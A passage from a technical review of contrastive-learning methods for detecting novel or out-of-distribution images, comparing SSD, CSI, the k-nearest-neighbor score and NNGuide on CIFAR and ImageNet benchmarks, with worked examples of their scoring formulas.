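The accuracy column measures how useful the features are for classifying CIFAR-10. The two columns rise together, which supports Sehwag and colleagues' explanation that a low temperature lets the loss saturate before the features are good. The table stops at 0.5, so it does not show the best temperature, though Winkens and colleagues recommended 1 for their jointly trained network.

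The size of the network had little effect on most novel datasets. The number of passes through the data and the batch size mattered most for CIFAR-100, the hardest of the four novel datasets. A larger batch gives each anchor more negatives. More training images helped on all four, and because SSD needs no labels, the added images don't have to be labeled. With STL-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, adding 10,000 unlabeled images to the 5,000 training images raised AUROC from 94.7% to 99.4%.

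### One known class

Outlier detection is harder for contrastive training when there is only one known class. *No Shifted Augmentations (2023)* attributes this to the even spread of embeddings over the sphere. This spread helps when the images belong to many classes, but when they all belong to one class, it leaves no compact region for an outlier to fall outside.

Sehwag and colleagues therefore changed the training for this setting. They added a small penalty that pulls each embedding towards the average of its batch, and lowered the temperature from 0.5 to 0.1 to reduce the separation between individual images. Lowering the temperature for this purpose is hard to reconcile with Wang and Liu's experiments, in which lower temperatures spread CIFAR-10 embeddings more evenly, so the penalty may account for more of the benefit.

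SSD reached an average AUROC of 90.0% when each CIFAR-10 class in turn was treated as the known one, compared with 64.8% for Deep SVDD and 57.5% for a network with random weights. CSI, which also treats rotated images as different images during training, reached 94.3% and scored higher than SSD on all ten classes. Its largest leads were on deer (93.9% against 84.8%) and birds (93.1% against 84.2%).

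### A few examples of the novel data

SSD also has a few-shot version, which drops the assumption that the designer has no novel data. It uses one or five images from each class of the novel dataset. From these it estimates a second mean and covariance, and the score becomes

s(z) = (z − μ_in)ᵀ Σ_in⁻¹ (z − μ_in) − (z − μ_ood)ᵀ Σ_ood⁻¹ (z − μ_ood)

An image scores high when it is far from the known data and close to the novel examples. If both groups were Gaussian, the difference between these two distances would equal twice the logarithm of the ratio of the novel density to the known density, plus a constant that does not change the ranking.

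The main difficulty is estimating Σ_ood. When CIFAR-10 is the novel dataset, five images per class give only 50 images, and the covariance of 50 points has zero variance along almost all of the 2,048 directions. It therefore has no inverse. Sehwag and colleagues use a shrinkage estimator by Ledoit and Wolf, which blends the measured covariance S with an equal variance in every direction:

Σ = (1 − ρ) S + ρ v I

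Here v is the average of S's eigenvalues, I is the identity matrix and ρ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method computes from the data. If S has eigenvalues 1 and 0, then v is 0.5, and with ρ = 0.2 the eigenvalues become 0.9 and 0.1. Neither is zero, so the inverse exists.

With CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 novel, the shrunken covariance raised AUROC from 69.6% to 77.1%. Making ten randomly altered copies of each example raised it further, to 78.3%. With 1,000 novel images, it reached 89.4%. The average gain over all datasets was much smaller, at 1.6 points with one example per class and 2.1 with five. In one case, with STL-10 known and CIFAR-100 novel, five examples per class lowered AUROC from 94.8% to 90.0%.

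These figures are not comparable with those of detectors that use no novel data. The examples come from the same classes as the test images, which the OpenOOD benchmark does not allow. The few-shot version suits a designer who knows what kind of outlier to expect, such as a defect that has already occurred a few times in a factory.

### SSD+ and class labels

When labels are available, Sehwag and colleagues use SSD+, which replaces NT-Xent with SupCon and keeps the rest of the procedure, including the single cluster. The KNN+ detector also starts from a SupCon network but scores images by neighbor distance.

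SSD+ reached an average AUROC of 92.4% over the same four CIFAR pairs, compared with 88.7% for SSD and 91.6% for the method by Winkens and colleagues, which used a wider network. But the SSD+ average mixes two scores. With CIFAR-100 known and CIFAR-10 novel, the Mahalanobis score reached only 72.1%, just 2.5 points higher than SSD's score without labels. For that pair, the average instead uses 78.3%, obtained from the maximum softmax probability of a small classifier trained on the embeddings. Using 72.1% lowers the average to 90.9%, below the result of Winkens and colleagues.

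## Why does CSI treat a rotated image as a different image?

SSD keeps SimCLR's choice of pairs, in which every altered copy of a photograph is a positive. SimCLR leaves out some alterations, such as rotation, because Chen and colleagues found that they can make the features worse for classification. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) found in *CSI* that novel images become easier to detect if training pushes a photograph's rotated copies away from it instead of pulling them closer.

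The effect is large when the known data contain a single class. When Tack and colleagues trained ordinary SimCLR on one CIFAR-10 class at a time, its average AUROC was 87.9%. Adding rotation as another positive alteration lowered this to 76.5%. Their full method, which uses rotated copies as negatives, reached 94.3%. They call an alteration used this way a *shifting transformation* because it moves an image away from the distribution of the known data. CSI stands for "contrasting shifted instances".

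### The loss

CSI normally uses four rotations: 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Take the earlier batch of four photographs (two dogs, a cat and a truck). CSI makes four rotated versions of each, which gives 16 images, and then two random views of every version, which gives 32 views. It applies the NT-Xent loss to these as if the batch held 16 unrelated photographs:

L_con = NT-Xent(B₀ ∪ B₉₀ ∪ B₁₈₀ ∪ B₂₇₀),

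where B₉₀ is the batch rotated by 90 degrees, and so on. A view of the first dog upright has one positive, the other upright view of the same photograph. It has 30 negatives. Six of them show the same dog at other angles, and 24 come from the other three photographs.

The six rotated views are probably the hardest negatives, since they share the dog's fur and background. At CSI's temperature of 0.5, a negative at cosine 0.8 is pushed away about four times as strongly as one at cosine 0.1. To separate the rotated views, the network has to encode orientation, which is easier if its features capture where a dog's head and legs usually are.

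CSI also trains a small classifier, a single linear layer on the encoder's output, to predict which of the four rotations an image has undergone. Its loss L_cls is the cross-entropy averaged over all 32 views, and guessing gives log 4, about 1.39. The total loss is

L_CSI = L_con + λ L_cls,

with λ = 1 in all the experiments.

Tack and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 for 1,000 passes through the data. Each batch of 512 images includes the rotated copies, so it holds only 128 different photographs. One pass processes four times as many images as a pass of SimCLR.

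### The score

For a new image x, CSI starts with a score that works for any contrastive network:

s(x) = [largest cosine between z(x) and a training embedding] × ‖z(x)‖

Here z(x) is the unnormalized output of the projection head, which SSD discards. A high score means the image looks known. For example, an image with a largest cosine similarity of 0.9 and a z(x) of length 20 scores 18, while one with 0.7 and 15 scores 10.5.

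The score includes the embedding's length even though NT-Xent normalizes embeddings before comparing them. Tack and colleagues observed that known images still end up with longer embeddings than novel ones. They suspect that lengthening the embeddings is an easy way to reduce the angle between two views, since a fixed gap spans a smaller angle farther from the origin. Other detectors remove the length as a nuisance, but on one-class CIFAR-10 the length alone gave an AUROC of 92.7%, compared with 90.1% for the cosine alone and 93.3% for their product.

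CSI then rotates the test image to each of the four angles and scores it against training images rotated to the same angle. It divides each score by the average length of the training embeddings at that angle, so that no angle dominates, and adds the results.

The CSI score is the sum of the contrastive term and a classifier term. For each angle, CSI takes the classifier's logit for the rotation it applied and again divides it by the average for training images. A network that has learned orientation only from horses should give lower logits for a rotated truck.

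Finally, CSI averages this score over random crops and color changes of the test image. Increasing the number of samples per image from 4 to 40 raised AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 from 92.2% to 94.1%. Fixing the crops at 54% of the image area, the middle of the range used in training, raised it to 94.3%.

### Choosing the shifting transformation

Tack and colleagues choose the transformation with a measure they call *OOD-ness*. They train an ordinary SimCLR network on the known images, treat transformed copies of those images as novel, and compute the AUROC of the score s(x), so the measure needs no novel images. They look for transformations that have high OOD-ness but still produce meaningful images. The table gives the OOD-ness of six candidates and the AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 when each is used as a positive or a negative. All figures are percentages, and the baseline AUROC without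 any of them is 87.9.

| Transformation | OOD-ness | AUROC as positive | AUROC as negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 85.2 | 76.5 | 94.3 |
| Shuffling parts of the image | 83.8 | 73.1 | 90.7 |
| Cutout (blanking out a patch) | 79.5 | 84.3 | 88.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 76.0 | 88.0 | 89.2 |
| Gaussian noise | 74.4 | 85.5 | 89.3 |
| Sobel filter (keeping edges) | 69.2 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

The two transformations with the highest OOD-ness hurt most when used as positives and helped most when used as negatives. OOD-ness is a poor guide to the other four, since Cutout ranks third but helped less than blur or noise. Results from six transformations on one dataset support choosing the transformation with the highest OOD-ness, but they do not show that OOD-ness predicts how much a transformation will help.

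Some alterations still have to be used as positives, meaning the model learns to treat the altered image as the same image. Without random cropping as a positive, SimCLR's AUROC fell to 55.7%, close to chance, and without color distortion it fell to 78.8%. Real images from outside the known data also made poor negatives. Tack and colleagues explain that the contrastive loss also pushes the outside images away from one another, an extra task that does not help detect novelty. Combining rotation with noise, blur or shuffling raised AUROC by only about 0.3 points.

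### Which parts produce the gain

Rotated negatives without the classifier gave an AUROC of 91.6% on one-class CIFAR-10. The classifier loss without any contrastive loss gave 88.6%, hardly more than SimCLR's 87.9%. Using both gave 94.3%. Each network used the score that matches its loss, so these differences reflect changes in scoring as well as training.

A separate test kept the fully trained network and varied only the score. The simple score s(x), computed on a single view, reached 91.3%, 3.4 points above SimCLR, so more than half of CSI's total gain comes from better embeddings. The contrastive term, summed over rotations and averaged over random views, reached 93.3%, and the classifier term alone reached 93.8%. Together they reached 94.3%, so they mostly detect the same images. At test time, comparison with the nearest training images adds only half a point to the rotation classifier's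 result.

CSI's embeddings are better than SimCLR's for novelty detection but not for classification. A linear classifier trained on features learned from unlabeled CIFAR-10 was 90.2% accurate with CSI and 90.5% with SimCLR.

CSI also needs very few stored training embeddings. Tack and colleagues clustered the normalized training embeddings at each rotation with k-means and kept only the cluster centers. On one-class CIFAR-10, keeping 50 centers per rotation instead of all 5,000 training images, or 1%, gave an AUROC of 94.22%, compared with 94.31% for the full set. On ImageNet-30, a set of 30 ImageNet classes, the reduction lowered AUROC by 0.6 points. The small loss is less surprising because the stored embeddings affect only the cosine part of the score, not the length or the classifier's logits.

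### Results without labels

In the main one-class tests, CSI improved most over the best earlier detector on the dataset that had been hardest. The earlier detectors in this table all train a network to predict how an image was rotated or otherwise altered. The CIFAR-100 test uses the dataset's 20 broad groups as classes. The figures are average AUROC in percent.

| Known data, one class at a time | Best earlier detector | CSI |
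|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-100 (20 groups) | 79.8 | 89.6 |
| ImageNet-30 | 85.7 | 91.6 |

CSI's AUROC varies widely between pairs of classes, which the averages don't show. With cats as the known class, it was 67.0% for dogs and 92.8% for ships. With deer known and horses novel, it was 69.0%. Swapping the known and novel classes can also change the result. AUROC was 99.3% with cars known and airplanes novel, but 74.1% with airplanes known and cars novel.

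CSI's advantage over SSD disappears when the known data contain many classes. With unlabeled CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, CSI had an AUROC of 89.2%, and SSD had 89.5% with the same network size and temperature but no rotation. A detector trained to predict rotations and translations had 82.3%. Rotated negatives seem to matter most when the known images vary little.

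On unlabeled ImageNet-30, CSI scored 97.1% on photographs of dogs and 78.3% on Places-365, a collection of scenes. The earlier methods could barely detect the scenes, scoring between 51% and 53%.

Tack and colleagues also found a flaw in two popular test sets, small versions of LSUN (photographs of scenes) and ImageNet. Faulty resizing had left visible noise in the images. They tested a score that uses no neural network and only compares the total difference between neighboring pixels with the training average. Its AUROC was 95.7% on LSUN and 90.5% on ImageNet, but fell to 44.1% and 52.8% on versions they resized correctly. CSI's AUROC also fell, from about 97.5% on both sets to 90.3% on LSUN and 93.3% on ImageNet. Older results on the faulty versions may therefore reflect detection of the noise.

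### Adding class labels

The labeled version of CSI combines each image's class with its rotation. CIFAR-10's ten classes become 40, so an upright dog and a sideways dog have different labels. The network trains with SupCon on these joint labels and needs no separate rotation loss. Tack and colleagues then train linear classifiers on the frozen features and use the maximum softmax probability as the novelty score, so these results do not involve neighbor distance. One variant averages the logits over the four rotations of the test image, which takes four times as long. All figures for CIFAR-10 are percentages:

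| Training | Classification accuracy | AUROC, CIFAR-100 novel | AUROC, SVHN novel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 93.0 | 85.8 | 88.6 |
| SupCon | 93.8 | 88.6 | 97.3 |
| Labeled CSI | 94.8 | 90.5 | 96.5 |
| Labeled CSI, averaged over rotations | 96.1 | 92.2 | 97.9 |

Labeled CSI also had better-calibrated probabilities. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 4.4 points, compared with 6.4 for cross-entropy, and averaging over rotations reduced CSI's gap to 3.5.

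The ImageNet-30 results show that the gain does not come from SupCon alone. SupCon had a lower AUROC than cross-entropy on five of the eight novel datasets, while labeled CSI, even without averaging, outperformed cross-entropy on all eight. On photographs of birds, for example, cross-entropy reached 88.0%, SupCon 86.3% and labeled CSI 93.4%. These figures come from a single training run.

### Textures and running cost

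Rotation is a poor choice for images that have no natural upright position. Tack and colleagues tested this with photographs of surface textures as the known data and textiles as the novel data. Rotating a texture usually gives another ordinary texture, so rotation scored lower than Gaussian noise on OOD-ness. CSI did better than plain SimCLR with noise but worse with rotation. Images of steel surfaces and aerial photographs also lack a natural upright position, and both occur in practical applications of novelty detection.

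CSI is also slow to run because it averages over random views of each test image. Yousef, Ackermann and colleagues (2022), in *No Shifted Augmentations (NSA)*, count 160 passes through the network per image. Tack and colleagues list 40 samples, which would make 160 if each of the four rotations used 40. SSD needs one pass. Keeping only 1% of the training embeddings saves memory and shortens the neighbor search but does not reduce the number of passes.

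### Two explanations for the gain

Tack and colleagues treat each rotated copy as a stand-in for a novel image. They argue that ordinary contrastive learning teaches a network to tell known images apart, and that using the rotated copies as negatives also teaches it to tell known images from unfamiliar ones.

In *Learning and Evaluating Representations for Deep One-class Classification*, Sohn, Li and colleagues (2020) developed nearly the same loss as CSI at the same time, without the rotation classifier, but they explain it differently. They argue that contrastive training on a single known class is weaker because it spreads the embeddings evenly over a sphere. Using rotated copies as negatives forces the network to fit four orientations onto that sphere, which leaves less room for the upright images. These may then form a more compact group that novel images can fall outside.

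Sohn and colleagues supported this explanation by measuring how far the embeddings were from an even spread. They compared networks trained with and without rotated negatives, using batches of 32 to 512 images. The logarithm of this distance, measured at the projection head's output, had a correlation of 0.91 with AUROC computed from the same output and 0.77 with AUROC computed from the encoder's output. Rotated negatives and batch size can change an embedding in other ways, so the correlations alone do not show that compactness causes the gain.

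Two of their other experiments are harder to reconcile with the stand-in explanation. In one, they used mirror images as the negatives. A mirrored cat is still an ordinary cat, yet AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 was 90.7%, compared with 89.0% for ordinary contrastive training in their main results. In the other, they rotated the known images by random angles, so that a sideways image was no longer unusual. AUROC fell to 60.7% for a network trained to predict rotation but stayed about the same, at 92.4%, for the one trained with rotated negatives.

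CSI's classifier may explain why this second result differs from CSI's failure on textures, where rotated images are also ordinary. The classifier has to predict rotation, the task that broke down on randomly turned images. The method of Sohn and colleagues has no such classifier. It also did well on MVTec, a collection of photographs of manufactured objects and surfaces with defects, where rotated negatives raised AUROC from 80.2% to 86.5%. How a transformation changes an image still matters, since rotation helped much more than mirroring.

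The gain is fairly consistent across studies. On one-class CIFAR-10, rotated negatives without a classifier added 3.7 points for Tack and colleagues and about 3.5 for Sohn and colleagues. Yousef and colleagues found a gain of 4.4 points, from 86.3% to 90.7%. The rest of CSI's lead over SimCLR comes from combining the rotated negatives with the classifier.

### Do the negatives have to resemble the novel images?

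Choosing rotation is a guess about what the novel images will look like. Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, studied such guesses in 420 detection tasks. They did not test CSI, but tested three other detectors that learn from altered copies of known images. This training helped when the alterations resembled the test anomalies and could make detection worse when they did not. In one controlled task where the anomalies were flipped images, a detector trained with flipped copies had an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.67 for one trained with cutout.

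An average gain can hide losses on particular classes. With airplanes as the known class, training one detector on rotated copies improved its average AUROC and its detection of birds, frogs and deer, but made it worse at detecting cars and trucks, which the version without rotated copies had detected easily. CSI's results for airplanes have a similar pattern, with AUROCs of 95.8% for birds and 96.2% for frogs but 74.1% for cars and 82.8% for trucks. We would need the same breakdown for ordinary SimCLR to tell whether rotation caused this weakness.

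Yoo and colleagues criticize researchers who choose alterations to suit each test set, because a designer who has never seen the anomalies cannot do this. Choosing alterations by OOD-ness partly avoids this problem, since it requires only known images. But OOD-ness measures how different the altered images are from the known ones, and Yoo and colleagues' findings suggest that similarity to the actual novel images matters more.

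Some later methods try to estimate that similarity without labels. Yoo's *DSV* introduces a validation loss that approximates how well an alteration matches the anomalies, and reports that this loss selects better alterations than a wide range of alternatives on 21 real-world tasks. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) tunes the settings of the alterations using unlabeled data that contain both normal and anomalous images. This requires the designer to have some anomalies, even if they are unlabeled.

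### Replacing the fixed rotation

Rotation changes the meaning of some photographs more than others. A flower seen from above looks much the same at any angle, but a sideways car does not look like a normal car. In *Rethinking Rotation in Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2022) therefore decide for each image, without labels, whether its rotated copy is a positive or a negative. They report that this improves contrastive learning in general, but that does not establish that it improves novelty detection.

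*Enhancing Anomaly Detection Generalization through Knowledge Exposure* (2024) argues that always using the same rotation teaches the network to treat rotation itself as the sign of an anomaly. Its method measures how far several transformations move the images of each class, then uses the ones that move them least to make positives and the ones that move them most to make negatives. *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2024) also adapts the negatives to the data, and reports that one method then works for both industrial defects and new classes of object.

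Small defects are a particular problem for rotated negatives, because rotation changes the whole image and a scratch changes only a few pixels. *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter* cites an earlier test on industrial objects in which a network trained with rotation had an average AUROC of 73.1%, compared with 90.9% for one trained on copies with a piece cut out and pasted elsewhere. *Dissolving Is Amplifying* (2023) argues that contrastive training with shifting transformations gives the network no mechanism for learning fine detail, so it adds "dissolving" transformations to provide one.

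Yousef and colleagues remove shifted negatives. They trained SimCLR on single CIFAR-10 classes for much longer than usual. Its AUROC peaked within a few hundred epochs and then fell sharply, while the features remained about as good for classification. The embeddings had become more evenly spread over the sphere, which fits the explanation by Sohn and colleagues. To reduce this effect, Yousef and colleagues normalize the encoder's output before the projection head, so that the network can reduce the loss only by changing the directions of its embeddings. This kept the embeddings more compact and made the later fall in AUROC much smaller.

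Normalization raised SimCLR's AUROC on one-class CIFAR-10 from 86.3% to 88.9%, and adding shifted negatives raised it further to 92.9%, so the negatives are still useful on these images after normalization. The best version without shifted negatives trains with SimSiam, which uses only positive pairs, and adds up scores from several layers of the network. It reached 92.5% with a single pass per test image, compared with 94.3% for CSI. When 10% of the training images were unmarked outliers, it did better than CSI, at 88.5% against 84.5%.

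## How does the k-nearest-neighbor score work?

CSI scores a new image partly by its similarity to the nearest training image, but also uses rotations, random crops and a rotation classifier. Sun and colleagues kept only the comparison with training images. Their k-NN score requires no extra training, so it can be used with an existing network.

### The algorithm

The detector passes every training image through the encoder, divides each embedding by its length and stores the results z₁, …, zₙ. It treats a new image x the same way to get its normalized embedding z, sorts the stored embeddings by their distance from z and computes

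r_k(x) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖,

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th nearest. The detector flags x as novel if r_k(x) exceeds a cutoff, which the designer sets using only known images, as in SSD.

For example, suppose the sphere is a circle and the training embeddings lie at 0, 5, 10, 90, 95 and 100 degrees. With k = 2, a test point at 6 degrees has neighbors 1 and 4 degrees away. An angle of θ corresponds to a straight-line distance of 2 sin(θ/2), so the score, which is the distance to the second neighbor, is 2 sin 2°, or 0.07. A test point at 50 degrees is 40 degrees from its two nearest neighbors and scores 0.68. No training point scores above 0.17 against the other five, so a cutoff of 0.2 accepts the point at 6 degrees and rejects the one at 50.

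A k above 1 protects against stray training images. If the training set also held one mislabeled image at 50 degrees, the test point there would score 0 with k = 1 but still 0.68 with k = 2. A k that is too large causes a different error. With k = 4 and the original six points, the fourth-nearest neighbor of the test point at 6 degrees is in the other cluster, 84 degrees away, so the point scores 1.34. The point at 50 degrees scores only 0.77, so the detector wrongly ranks the point at 6 degrees as more novel.

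### How new is the idea?

Neighbor distances are an old tool for finding outliers. *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection* (Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen, 2020) cites a 2002 paper by Eskin and colleagues for the k-NN version, published in a book on data mining in computer security. The local outlier factor, a related method from 2000, compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbors, and treats the point as an outlier if it is more isolated than they are.

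Bergman and colleagues' detector, DN2, embeds images with a ResNet trained on ImageNet. It scores a new image by the average squared distance from its embedding to the k nearest training embeddings, without normalizing the embeddings. Bergman and colleagues found that k = 2 usually worked best, though the differences were small. They also complained that most recent papers on image anomaly detection neither used k-NN nor compared against it. *PANDA* (2020) describes DN2 as a baseline, and also describes a version that locates defects. That version gives every pixel a descriptor built from three blocks of the network and measures its distance to the nearest pixel descriptors in the training images.

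Sun and colleagues describe their paper as the first to show that nearest-neighbor distance works for OOD detection, although they cite DN2 and other earlier k-NN detectors. They argue that anomaly detection concerns a single known class, while OOD detection also requires classifying the known images. This distinction only partly holds, because Bergman and colleagues also tested DN2 with nine CIFAR-10 classes known and the tenth novel. In those tests, DN2's average AUROC was 71.7%, compared with 61.7% for a detector trained to recognize geometric changes to images.

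CSI also weakens the claim. It takes the cosine similarity between an image and its nearest training image, then multiplies it by the length of the image's embedding. The cosine similarity alone ranks images in the same order as the k-NN score with k = 1, and Tack and colleagues tested CSI with all ten CIFAR-10 classes as known. Sun and colleagues' contribution is therefore narrower than "first study" suggests. They used neighbor distance alone on networks trained to separate the known classes, worked out which choices make it work, and showed that it scales to ImageNet.

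They also compared it with older outlier detectors on the same SupCon embeddings of CIFAR-10. The k-NN score had an FPR95 of 11.07% and an AUROC of 97.93%, compared with 40.06% and 93.47% for the local outlier factor. The gap may arise because SupCon packs each class tightly. A test image from a known class that falls slightly outside its cluster would then look isolated compared with its crowded neighbors, so the local outlier factor would flag it as novel.

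### Choosing k

Sun and colleagues tried ten values of k between 1 and 5,000 and used a validation procedure from the Outlier Exposure paper to choose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, CIFAR-100 has 500 and ImageNet has a little over 1,000, so the chosen k ranges from 1% of a class to most of one. These values give no simple rule for choosing k, so a designer has to repeat the validation for a new dataset.

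A small k, like DN2's, makes the score more sensitive to anomalies hidden among the training images. Bergman and colleagues therefore added a cleaning step for unchecked training sets. It computes each training image's distance to its nearest neighbors within the set and discards the half with the largest distances. With this step, DN2's accuracy fell much less as the share of hidden anomalies grew. Half is far more than the expected share of anomalies, but DN2 can discard that many images because it needs very few for training.

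### Why the embeddings need normalizing

The raw distance between two embeddings depends on their lengths as well as the angle between them:

‖u − v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² − 2 ‖u‖ ‖v‖ cos θ

Known images tend to have longer embeddings than novel ones. At a given angle, two long vectors lie farther apart than two short ones, so a known image can be far from its own neighbors. Suppose a known image and its k-th nearest neighbor both have embeddings of length 20, 40 degrees apart. The raw distance between them is 13.7. A novel image has an embedding of length 10, and its k-th neighbor has length 12 and lies 60 degrees away. The raw distance is 11.1, so the novel image wrongly appears more familiar. After the embeddings are normalized to unit length, the distances are 0.68 for the known image and 1.0 for the novel one, so the known image correctly appears more familiar.

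On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with SupCon, Sun and colleagues report that normalization reduced FPR95 by 61.05 points, to 38.47%. Without it, the detector must have accepted about 99.5% of the novel images. Random scores would accept only 95%, so novel images were getting slightly more normal scores than known ones from the raw distance.

Raw distances work with some networks, as DN2 shows. DN2's encoder learned from ImageNet rather than from the task's normal images, so there may be less reason to expect those images to have longer embeddings than the anomalies. Bergman and colleagues did not test this explanation.

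### When does length carry information?

CSI uses the same observation about length in the opposite way:

| | CSI's nearest-image term | k-NN score |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Projection head's output | Encoder's output |
| Neighbor | Nearest | k-th nearest |
| Length of the new embedding | Multiplies the similarity | Removed |

Suppose two new images each have a cosine similarity of 0.9 with their nearest training image, but one has an embedding of length 20 and the other of length 10. CSI multiplies the similarity by the length, so the images score 18 and 9, and the one with the shorter embedding ranks as more novel. The k-NN score with k = 1 is 0.45 for both because it scales embeddings to unit length before measuring distance. The two methods don't contradict each other, since a long embedding can make a known image look novel if distance is measured without this scaling, but makes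 it look known in CSI's product.

Tack and colleagues found that length was the stronger of CSI's two signals on all three of their one-class benchmarks. The gap was largest on ImageNet-30, where cosine alone had an AUROC of 83.2%, length alone 88.6% and the product 89.3%. They also trained an ordinary SimCLR network on CIFAR-10 and tracked how well length separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. The separation improved during training, which suggests that the contrastive loss produces it.

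*On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) supports this with SimCLR and SimSiam networks trained on CIFAR-10 for 512 epochs. The average embedding length was slightly lower on CIFAR-10 test images than on training images, and much lower on CIFAR-100. The pattern was the same with the datasets swapped.

In an ordinary classifier, embedding length has a more obvious cause, because a longer embedding can produce a larger logit and a lower cross-entropy loss on the training images. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) uses the size of a network's internal features as a novelty score. Some blocks of the network separate known from novel images better than others, so the method makes imitation novel images out of known ones and picks the block where the feature sizes of the two differ most. The paper notes in its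 discussion of earlier work that length can also mislead, because unrecognizable or deliberately altered images can activate a network strongly.

*Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2020) reports that a trained network's embeddings of novel images gather around one center, and the paper's detector flags images that lie close to that center. Tack and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a two-dimensional plot of SimCLR embeddings, with the novel images near the middle and the known ones spread around them, though they warn that such plots can distort the true arrangement.

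Other results favor removing length. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) fits a separate density model to a classifier's features, and normalizing the features first strongly improved detection of far-OOD images. The paper gives the example of a perfect picture of a cat that a density model might reject just because its embedding is unusually long. Müller and Hein shrank the embeddings of novel images without changing their directions, and at about half the original length, a Mahalanobis detector accepted all of them. They also found cases that break the basic assumptions of length-based detectors, and suggest that these detectors may need specially trained networks.

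The length of a feature vector therefore seems most trustworthy when a contrastive loss has trained the encoder on the known images, as in CSI. For an arbitrary pretrained classifier, normalizing the vectors is the safer default. No one has directly compared CSI with the k-NN score on the full ImageNet, partly because CSI takes so long to train. Sun and colleagues left it out of their ImageNet test after estimating that training would take three months on eight graphics cards.

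### Layer, averaging and clipping

On the same ImageNet network, Sun and colleagues found that using the encoder's output gave a lower FPR95 than using the projection head's output on all four novel datasets. They attribute this to the head's output having only 128 numbers, compared with the encoder's 2,048, and so preserving less information.

Replacing the k-th distance with the average distance to the k nearest neighbors barely changed the results, and the k-th distance was kept because it is easier to analyze mathematically. Park, Jung and Teoh (2023), in *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also found little difference between the two on another ResNet-50. Averaging the similarities raised AUROC from 90.19% to 90.71% but worsened FPR95 from 42.73% to 43.96%.

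Clipping the activations with ReAct helped much more. ReAct caps every entry of the embedding at a fixed limit before the detector computes its score. With a cap of 2, for example, (1.2, 0.8, 9) becomes (1.2, 0.8, 2). Novel images sometimes produce a few very large entries, and one such entry can determine the direction of the whole vector. The entries for known images rarely exceed the cap, so clipping changes their embeddings less. With ReAct, the k-NN score's FPR95 fell from 38.47% to 26.45%, and its AUROC rose from 90.91% to 93.76%.

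This gain may depend on the network. Park and colleagues combined ReAct with several scores on their own ResNet-50 and tested them on the same four kinds of novel data. The k-NN score had an FPR95 of 42.42%, worse than the energy score's 32.69%.

### Storage and search time

Storing all 1.28 million ImageNet training embeddings takes about 10 gigabytes, at 2,048 single-precision numbers each. Sun and colleagues found that a random 1% of them worked nearly as well if k was reduced in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. FPR95 rose from 38.47% to 39.18%, and AUROC fell from 90.91% to 90.55%. On a network trained with cross-entropy, the smaller set did slightly better. One percent is about 13 images per class, so the score works with only a rough outline of where each class lies.

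Search time is also modest. With Faiss, a library for fast neighbor search, the detector took 10.47 milliseconds per image when searching the full training set and 7.04 when searching 1% of it. The softmax score also took 7.04 milliseconds, so searching 1% of the training set added no measurable time to running the network. SSD+ took 28.31 milliseconds.

Clustering is another way to shrink the stored set. Bergman and colleagues replaced the training embeddings of each CIFAR-10 class with a few k-means centers. With one class known at a time, a single center gave an AUROC of 91.9%, compared with 92.5% for the full set. When the known data form one compact group, neighbor distance has little advantage over distance to the group's center.

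### Combining neighbors with the classifier

The k-NN score does not use the class boundaries that the network's classifier has learned. Park and colleagues argue that this makes it weak on near-OOD images. In their example, a fox may fall in the narrow gap between cats and dogs, close to both. A classifier score is low near such a boundary, but it can be overconfident far from all the training data, where neighbor distance is reliable.

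Their method, NNGuide, multiplies the two kinds of evidence. Let s(x) be the classifier's confidence in an image, by default the negative energy. The score is

S(x) = s(x) · (1/k) Σᵢ sᵢ cos(zᵢ, z),

where the sum runs over the k training images with the largest products sᵢ cos(zᵢ, z), and sᵢ is the classifier's confidence in training image i. A high score means that the image looks known. Suppose a new image has a confidence of 10 and k = 2. If its neighbors have confidences 12 and 8 and cosines 0.9 and 0.8, the average product is 8.6 and the score is 86. If the cosines were 0.3 and 0.2, the score would be 26 despite the same confidence. The weights sᵢ also make the search prefer training images that the classifier finds typical. A training image with confidence 4 and cosine 0.95 has a product of only 3.8, so it would not be among the two neighbors in the first case.

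Park and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The figures are percentages averaged over five novel datasets.

| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN | 42.73 | 90.19 |
| Energy | 40.01 | 90.80 |
| k-NN multiplied by energy | 33.53 | 92.17 |
| NNGuide without the weights sᵢ | 36.23 | 91.81 |
| Weighted neighbor term alone | 30.31 | 91.58 |
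| NNGuide | 27.81 | 92.89 |

Weighting the neighbors by confidence accounts for most of the improvement in FPR95 over plain k-NN. Multiplying by the new image's own energy lowers FPR95 by a further 2.5 points. It also makes the score depend on embedding length again, as in CSI, because logits grow with the length of the embedding.

NNGuide needs both a good classifier and good features. On CIFAR-100, it lowered FPR95 only from 66.27% with the energy score to 64.56%, using a ResNet-18 that Park and colleagues describe as poorly trained for the purpose. Replacing the energy score with a distance score such as Mahalanobis gave inconsistent gains.

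### Fewer features per class

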